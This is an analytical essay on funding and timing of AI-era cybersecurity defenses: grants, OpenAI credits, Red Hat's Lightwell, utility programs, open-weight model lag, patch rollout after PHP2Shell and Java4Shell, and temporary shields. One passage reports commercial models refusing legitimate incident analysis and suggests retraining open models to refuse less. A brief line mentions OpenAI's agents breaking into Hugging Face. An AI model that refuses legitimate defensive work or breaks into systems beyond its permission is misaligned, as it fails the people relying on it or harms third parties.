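In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* and an AWS post give the same total. AWS put its own additional contribution at $2.5 million. Two of the foundation's security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers cope with the surge in vulnerability reports.

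The grants announced by the Linux Foundation are the most flexible money of all because they can pay people. They would employ about 80 engineers for a year at $150,000 each. But they are small for the task. Alpha-Omega's co-founder hopes to bring AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects, and even across 100,000 projects the grants come to $125 each. When the grants were announced, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that funding alone would not solve the problem, but he thought the Open Source Security Foundation could help by supporting maintainers in sorting reports. Money can't quickly produce more people with ten years' knowledge of a program, but it can let a volunteer who already has that knowledge work on it full-time.

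OpenAI's commitment is 80 times as large and takes a different form. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on September 3, promises $1 billion in subsidized access to OpenAI's security models, along with training and technical support. OpenAI wants defenders to use up the subsidy within six months, by about early March 2027. Priority goes to water and power operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI was still inviting applications in an October 7 copy of its *Daybreak* page.

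Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products. If OpenAI's list prices exceed its computing costs, the credits cost it less than their face value, and some recipients will become paying customers. The credits are still valuable to teams that can use them. At the median OpenAI researcher's rate of $600 a day, $1 billion would cover about 13,000 people for six months of working days.

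Most small utilities have no one who can spend that much time working with a model. Credits also can't buy a new controller or pay a contractor to visit the plant. After the summer's attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use and other help. It reports that teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept running. That suggests the tools are useful to people who already have expert help, but OpenAI didn't say how many utilities or fixes were involved.

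OpenAI also held a meeting in September for utilities that together serve more than half of the US population. Help Net Security points out that this figure measures attendance at the meeting. One meeting can cover that many people only if large utilities attend, and those are the ones best able to pay without outside help.

The largest commitment is to a commercial product. In May, IBM and Red Hat, the open-source software company it owns, committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to Project Lightwell, which finds and repairs flaws in open-source software and delivers the repaired versions to subscribers. Its early users were eleven banks and payment companies, including JPMorganChase and Visa. IBM and Red Hat didn't say over how many years they would spend the money. It comes to about $250,000 per engineer, perhaps a year or two of employment, so it probably includes the pay of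 many people who already worked there.

Lightwell has expanded quickly since then. In July, Red Hat began selling access to more than 6,500 repaired packages. A second service lets companies submit flaws privately and ask for priority repairs. It initially accepted only financial companies. According to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes*, it became generally available in the autumn, by which time IBM and Red Hat had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. On December 1, Red Hat announced that customers could also buy access to the packages through AWS.

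The subscription turns part of a public good into something a company can sell. Red Hat sends its fixes back to the original projects, so people who don't subscribe can eventually benefit too. Subscribers pay to get a tested fix early, for the old version they run, with the paperwork regulators want. Universities, nongovernmental organizations and think tanks have had free access to the repaired packages since August. But paying customers' requests largely determine which software gets attention first, and few of those customers rely on a library that matters mostly to rural clinics.

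Two smaller efforts aim directly at utilities. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) describes one, a foundation that the consulting company Accenture, the security company Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organization, launched in October. It offers software, equipment, installation help and training to up to 500 water, power and gas utilities, with no time limit. Accenture (2026) says the $10 million covers both funding and services, so only part of it is cash.

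The other effort, the Water Watch Center, is a partnership between the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers. It pays security companies to monitor rural utilities' networks and advise their staff (Geller 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 100 water systems had contacted it by late November (Teale 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*).

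| Commitment | Size | Form | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants through the Linux Foundation | $12.5 million | Cash | Open-source maintainers |
| OpenAI's Daybreak offer | $1 billion | Credits, training and support | Utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, maintainers |
| IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell | $5 billion | Commercial product | Banks and payment companies |
| Foundation by Accenture, Dragos and SANS | About $10 million | Funding and donated services | Up to 500 small utilities |

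Adding up the amounts in the table would be misleading because cash can pay a maintainer or a technician, credits can buy only one company's models, and IBM expects to earn back its $5 billion.

### Governments, donors and AI companies

Governments usually fund public goods, because they can tax everyone who benefits. In software security, the US government has mostly reorganized what it already has. Gold Eagle, a program the White House launched in July 2026 to receive reports of flaws and speed up patches, relies on existing federal authorities and resources, Poireault reports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and utilities defend their networks, is expected to take part. But the Trump administration had asked Congress to cut the agency's fiscal year 2026 budget by about $495 million, to roughly $2.4 billion. Greig writes that federal efforts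 to improve utilities' security have stagnated and that states are creating their own rules.

In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, though it let a few late-stage contracts run their course. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that these vaccines did not protect well against upper respiratory infections and that the money would go to other types of vaccine. His judgment about ordinary respiratory infections leaves out the main advantage of mRNA in an emergency, which is speed, as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine showed.

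Half a billion dollars could have funded about 58 commitments the size of CEPI's first to Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine, which was up to $8.6 million. Cheaper design work doesn't replace the lost funding, because after the first weeks most of a vaccine project's spending goes to animal studies, manufacturing and trials.

Philanthropy covers some of the gaps. It already pays for much of the metagenomic sequencing of American wastewater. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025. Donors can fund work that has no customers, and they can decide faster than a legislature. But a few organizations supply most of this money, so a change of priorities at one of them can end a line of research.

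AI companies pay for a large part of interpretability and alignment research, and they have a commercial reason to, since customers don't want a model that deceives them. That reason is weaker for research that mainly protects people who aren't customers, or that helps competitors as much as the company that paid for it. Anthropic puts safety's share of its research computing at about 6%, but that figure excludes salaries, so it can't be used to work out a safety budget.

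### What open-weight models offer poorly funded defenders

Open-weight models can partly substitute for money. Anyone can download one, so a defender doesn't have to apply for access or worry that the provider will withdraw it. OpenAI, by contrast, gives its specialized security models only to organizations it has approved. A utility can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which lets it analyze a chlorine controller's program or a map of its network without sending either to another company.

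Open models are also useful when commercial ones refuse legitimate work. Siddik (2026) describes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* how commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face from analyzing real attack code after a break-in, because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. A defender can choose an open model that refuses less or retrain one for the purpose. Attackers can do the same, so the benefit to defenders is that they no longer face restrictions that attackers can avoid.

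An open model is free to download, but the hardware to run it costs money. If a server with eight high-end GPUs rents for $20 an hour, running it all year costs about $175,000, and running it for 40 hours a month costs $9,600 a year. Renting a server also gives up some of the privacy that made the open model attractive. Smaller models run on a good desktop computer, but they may miss flaws that a stronger model would find, or take much longer to find them. Open models also trail the best commercial ones by some months.

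Expertise is harder to replace, because somebody has to set up the model, give it the right files and tell a serious finding from a false one. A large company can hire that person, and Red Hat combines open and commercial models with its engineers in Lightwell. A utility with one technician can't, so open models will probably reach small operators through a shared service. If fifty utilities shared the server that runs all year, each would pay about $3,500. Speakers at a security conference in October suggested similar pooling, according to MeriTalk. One pointed to university-based regional security centers in Texas, where students get practical experience by helping organizations that lack experts.

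### Whether markets would pay anyway

A donor who funds a defense achieves little if companies would soon have funded it for profit. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) raises this objection to its own proposals. Markets may already have filled the best opportunities. Where they haven't, extra investment may only displace what companies would have spent, leaving the field where it would have been anyway. Automation may also make today's expensive work trivially cheap to repeat later.

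Forethought replies that these effects can take a year or two, long enough to matter if a threat arrives in the meantime. Donors can also choose work that markets reward poorly, or that AI will automate slowly because it needs people or experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. They can also show that a neglected application works, so that companies start to invest in it.

The figures for software support much of the objection. IBM and Red Hat committed 400 times as much to a commercial product as the seven donors gave in grants. The two companies contribute their fixes to the public projects, so companies that never subscribe should benefit too. Security is also a good business for AI companies, and a maintainer of a library that banks depend on will probably get help even without a charity. The case for donations is strongest for important projects with no rich users, and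 for maintainers' time, which no company has much reason to pay for on everyone's behalf.

The foundation that Accenture, Dragos and SANS set up can take 500 small utilities, at about $20,000 each. Accenture estimates that more than 50,000 utilities fall below the foundation's revenue limit, so it can serve about 1% of those eligible. Serving all of them at the same cost would take about $1 billion. OpenAI has offered that much, so cost alone doesn't explain why so few are served. The foundation adds installation and training, which require staff.

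A utility with severe funding shortages is a poor customer however good the product is, so time alone may not create a market, even though companies are already giving products away to utilities and some may later sell to them. DEF CON Franklin has been seeking philanthropic grants to pay for its monitoring, and its founder thinks the federal government ultimately has to step in, according to *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026).

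Companies fund biomedical research on a very large scale, but for diseases that people have now. Generate Biomedicines can afford two Phase 3 trials of an asthma antibody because millions of people have asthma. Invivyd expects customers for its COVID-19 antibody because the virus still circulates. Bundibugyo had caused two outbreaks in almost twenty years, and no company would have earned back the cost of a vaccine by stockpiling it. Commercial tools for designing antibodies will help against rare viruses too, so donors needn't pay for those. Their money is more useful for steps that have no buyer before an outbreak, such as early human trials and the collection of survivor samples.

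A government can promise in advance to buy a vaccine that meets set standards. It can also require operators to protect themselves and let them charge customers for the cost, although the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to check water systems' cybersecurity through state inspections lasted only seven months. Participants at the October conference proposed that data center companies that depend on a town's water help pay to secure it. This would help only some small utilities, because most towns have no data center.

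## Whether defenses would be in place in time

Once a defensive program has raised the money, researchers have to develop the defense, somebody has to check that it works and does no harm, and the people it protects have to install it or start using it. The defense is in time if all of this is finished before the dangerous capability is widely available.

When an AI company releases a model with a new capability, such as writing attacks on a certain kind of software, it can look for misuse and close accounts. Once another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, anyone can run a copy unsupervised. The time between the two releases is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have. Attackers may not have to wait that long, since some get what they need from closed models, as the intruder at the Monterrey water utility did. Defenders may have more time if a company gives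 them a new model some months before everyone else.

### How far open-weight models trail

From January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months on Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a gap of about three months.

The delay is longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro do about as well as closed models that came out four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from October 2026, of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't show that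 the gap is widening again.

The true delay between closed and open models could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it also notes that some companies that host open models may run them in degraded form, which would make the gap look larger than it is. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American evaluation, found the open-weight model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Such a model can still match a closed model from six months earlier.

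### An 18-month program

A hypothetical defensive program needs one month to raise money, 12 for research, two for validation and three for rollout. The table shows how the total time changes when some of these stages get faster, and how it compares with a four-month delay.

| Scenario | Funding | Research | Validation | Rollout | Total months | Compared with a 4-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
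| Today's pace | 1 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 14 late |
| Research 10 times as fast | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 7.2 | 3.2 late |
| Instant research | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 late |
| Research 10 times as fast, the rest twice as fast | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 late |
| Research 10 times as fast, money in hand, rollout in two weeks | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.3 early |

Faster research shortens the period of exposure by almost 11 months, a large gain, but the defense still comes late. Only changes to the other stages make it early. With tenfold faster research, the program would finish slightly too late if the delay were the six to seven months that Epoch measured for cyberattacks, but in time if it were eight months. The measurements of the delay aren't precise enough to show which would happen.

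The numbers in the table are invented, and the real ones vary widely between fields. A vaccine's trials and approval alone can take years, and a utility may wait years for a transformer. Rollout should be quickest in software, because copying a patch costs almost nothing.

### How long patches take to reach machines

Verizon's 2026 annual study of data breaches covers more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches where investigators know the entry point, up from 20% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Better patching would not have stopped all of these attacks, because some of the flaws had no patch yet.

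Verizon also examined how 13,000 organizations dealt with flaws that the US government lists as already exploited. They completely fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Part of the explanation is that organizations have more to fix. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the data that the security company Qualys supplied for the study. The number of vulnerable installations linked to the government's list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, but the share of installations still open four weeks after the flaw joined the list rose from 27% to 35% in a year. About 9% of the installations, or 47 million, have no prospect of a fix under current practices. The nine-day median is shorter than Verizon's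 43 days probably because an organization's last machine takes much longer to fix than its typical one.

Verizon suggests that these figures may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on people to sort flaws and to schedule and approve changes. Abbasi concludes that machines should do more of the work. Qualys has an interest in this conclusion because it sells products for that purpose, but four years of data suggest that more effort of the same kind won't be enough.

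Meanwhile attackers have become faster. Mandiant, Google's security division, measures the average time from a flaw's patch to its first exploitation. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates −7 days. A negative average means that attackers often exploit a flaw before its patch exists. Quick patching can't prevent those first attacks, but it can prevent the much larger number that usually follow.

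A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in the source code before they ship them to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would need only one click from the victim. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that projects now have to release fixes faster because agents can turn public clues into attacks, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

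Some security fixes never reach a released version. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched for projects whose maintainers had fixed a flaw in the main copy of their code but hadn't copied the fix into the release that people use. He says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) that his search returned thousands of results. Many of the changes refer to a security advisory by number, so attackers can find them with a simple search. Maintainers usually copy fixes by hand, and those who have set up automation often don't use it. An agent could run Nisimi's search for maintainers and propose the missing changes, so cheap automated research could remove much of the delay in releasing fixes.

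### PHP2Shell and Java4Shell

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In August 2026, researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz, working with Patch the Planet, found two flaws in it, which became known as PHP2Shell, that together could let a stranger take over a web server. The PHP Foundation planned to announce them together with the patches on October 21, but somebody leaked details the day before. Amazon later found that someone had tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

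The people who knew about the PHP flaws had a head start of about two months, but most defenders could not use it, because telling millions of server owners would also have told attackers. Even the groups that package PHP for others got only one day's notice. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent, so the warning could have come much earlier. The PHP team consists of one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

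Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, recorded thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions.

Owners also acted quickly at first. Censys, an internet-scanning company, saw about 4.3 million PHP services switch to a safe version on October 22 and about the same number on October 23. By the following Monday the rate had fallen to about 346,000 a day, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Nearly a week after the patches came out, 11.2 million services ran a safe version and 32.5 million did not, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

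Protection varied widely by PHP version. About 75% of services on the newest version, 8.5, were safe by that Monday, compared with just under half on 8.2 and 8.3. About 24 million of the 43 million services that report their version ran 8.1 or older, for which the foundation offered at most corrected source code, not a finished release. Only 8.8 million vulnerable services could simply install an official update. Updating them at 346,000 a day would take another 25 days, and the pace was still falling.

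These counts probably overstate the danger, because Linux distributions often patch an old version without changing its number. However, more than 58 million services don't show their version. Few victims have come forward, but a security consultant quoted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* said companies usually confirm break-ins weeks or months later.

The hard part for the owner of an old website is finding out whether the site still works on a supported version of PHP. Agents could do much of the testing and repair, which is ordinary engineering that millions of small owners have never been able to afford.

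On November 17, Calif published details of another flaw, Java4Shell, again early and after a leak. The flaw is in the part of Java that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as text, and attackers can exploit it only on servers with certain recent Intel and AMD processors. Java's maintainers had a fix, but each company that distributes its own build of Java releases it on its own schedule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*. Many products also contain a copy of Java that doesn't appear in the owner's inventory, so it is harder to track how widely the fix has been installed than it is for PHP's. Nobody had reported an attack by November 18.

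Java 18 to 20, 22 to 24 and 26 will get no fix because their makers no longer update them. Hacktron's *Java4Shell* describes a stopgap setting that also works on these versions. It turns off the faulty decoder, so Java uses a slower one. The owner still has to restart every Java program for the setting to take effect.

### Temporary shields

On November 23, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool that protects running Linux servers until their owners can install a patch. It uses small programs called shields, each of which blocks the one operation that an attack needs and lets ordinary requests through. An owner can see what a shield would block before turning on blocking. A person has to approve each shield before it takes effect.

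For Java4Shell, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a shield that checks text before Java decodes it. OpenAI reports that the shield, attached to a running copy of the search program Elasticsearch, stopped the attack without a restart. If shields like this worked widely, system owners could be protected within hours of a vulnerability's announcement and install the patch when convenient.

There is little evidence yet that Shirudo's shields work. Its builders designed and ran the single Java test themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche* reports the companies' claim that Shirudo also blocked PHP2Shell, but OpenAI's announcement describes only the Java test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* reports that an engineer at Isovalent, the Cisco subsidiary that worked on the tool, said his team often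 finds flaws with no suitable place in the Linux kernel to attach a shield. A shield may also miss a variation of the attack or block real customers.

Shirudo needs a modified Linux kernel and a security chip, and its makers don't consider it finished. Cruzado points out in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* that it also conflicts with several monitoring and networking tools that companies already use. An owner has to set all this up before a flaw appears, so Shirudo would mostly help companies that already run their servers well and would do little for a website that nobody has updated since 2022.

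### What made earlier rollouts fast or slow

Browser makers had the same problem and largely solved it by installing updates without waiting for users to decide. Google's Chrome did this from its launch in 2008. The next year, Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich found that three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the newest version, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera, whose users had to download each version themselves. Google later shortened the time between publishing a fix in the source code and shipping it, the same gap that Epoch exploited in Firefox. It cut the average from about 35 days to 15 in 2020 and moved to weekly security updates in 2023.

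Automatic updates can also spread mistakes. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Hospitals and power companies have good reason to test updates before installing them, because a failure there can affect many more people than a browser failing on one person's computer.

Encrypted websites also spread through automation. The encryption had existed since the 1990s, but website owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015 after about three years of preparation, issues free certificates to software that installs and renews them. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to about 81% in early 2020. Browser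 makers helped by warning visitors, and from July 2018 Chrome labeled every unencrypted site "Not secure". Even with free certificates, automatic installation and pressure from browsers, this increase took more than four years.

The Year 2000 problem arose because many old programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known about this since the 1970s, and each repair was simple, but they had to find every place that needed one, and there was no automatic way to install the repairs. About a fifth of the US government's most important systems were ready in May 1997, 92% by the end of March 1999 and more than 99% by December 1999. The Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the problem. The Government Accountability Office warned agencies that testing could take half of the effort or more.

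Companies and governments finished their Year 2000 computer repairs on time because they all faced the same indisputable deadline. Regulators also pressed banks and other companies to show their progress. Some of the money was probably wasted, since countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Nobody can give the managers of a water utility a comparable date for an attack by AI, so they have less reason to hurry.

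### Whether defenders lack research or its use

Some security specialists think defenders have plenty of research results but too little capacity to put them into practice, and conclude that more research is the wrong remedy. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine points out that machines now write patches far faster than companies install them, and that better AI for finding flaws doesn't give a company more hours when it can safely change its systems.

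In OpenSSF's survey of 308 people who work on software security, *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), 28% said fixes wait because of the risk of breaking something, and 22% cited a lack of time. Both reasons are partly about labor. If an agent could test an update on a copy of a company's systems and show that nothing breaks, fewer system owners would need to wait. The survey also found that 43% of teams with somebody responsible for AI threats fix most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams, though the teams with such a person may simply be better funded.

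Defense research itself can also be scarce. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) found that 16 major reviews cite 644 studies of attacks on AI systems and 518 of defenses against them. He attributes the difference partly to researchers' standards, which require an attack to work only once but a defense to hold against every attack that reviewers can think of. He also thinks deployed defenses are harder to build because they take industrial engineering that universities rarely do.

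The main reply to the specialists is that defenders can start first. In the 18-month example, a program with tenfold faster research is 3.2 months late, so it would be in time if it began 3.2 months before the closed model came out. Early-access programs such as Project Glasswing offer this kind of head start.

PHP2Shell shows why early access isn't enough. Defenders can't spread a patch secretly, so a head start on finding flaws mostly gives them time to write the fix. They would do better to use that time on work that reveals nothing to an attacker and helps against flaws nobody has found yet. For example, an owner can turn on automatic updates, move a website to a supported version of PHP or disconnect a pump controller from the internet without knowing what the next attack will look like.

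Open-weight models make this preparation more urgent, although defenders can use them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the same systems could fend off millions of attacks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI also warns that the shorter delay leaves defenders less time to prepare.

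The specialists' view fits programs whose results already exist but still need to be put to use. The clearest cases are patches for old software, advice for small water utilities, masks, and clean indoor air. The view also partly fits outbreak detection, because officials need a procedure for acting on an alarm.

An early start matters more for vaccines, since developers can complete the first human trials for a whole family of viruses before any of them spreads. It also helps with proofs and rewrites of widely used libraries. Attackers are already exploiting memory errors, so this work is useful as soon as it is done, and maintainers can ship a safer version in an ordinary update without revealing a particular flaw. Validation still takes time, as the long wait for a stable release of Bun showed.

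If a new model has a dangerous tendency, the danger begins when its developer starts to use it, perhaps months before the public release. Interpretability methods have to exist by then, so the delay of open-weight models is the wrong measure of the time available. Rollout is short because the developer can apply a new method to its own model straight away. But to have methods ready in time, researchers have to develop them on today's models, and they can't be sure the methods will still work on the next one.
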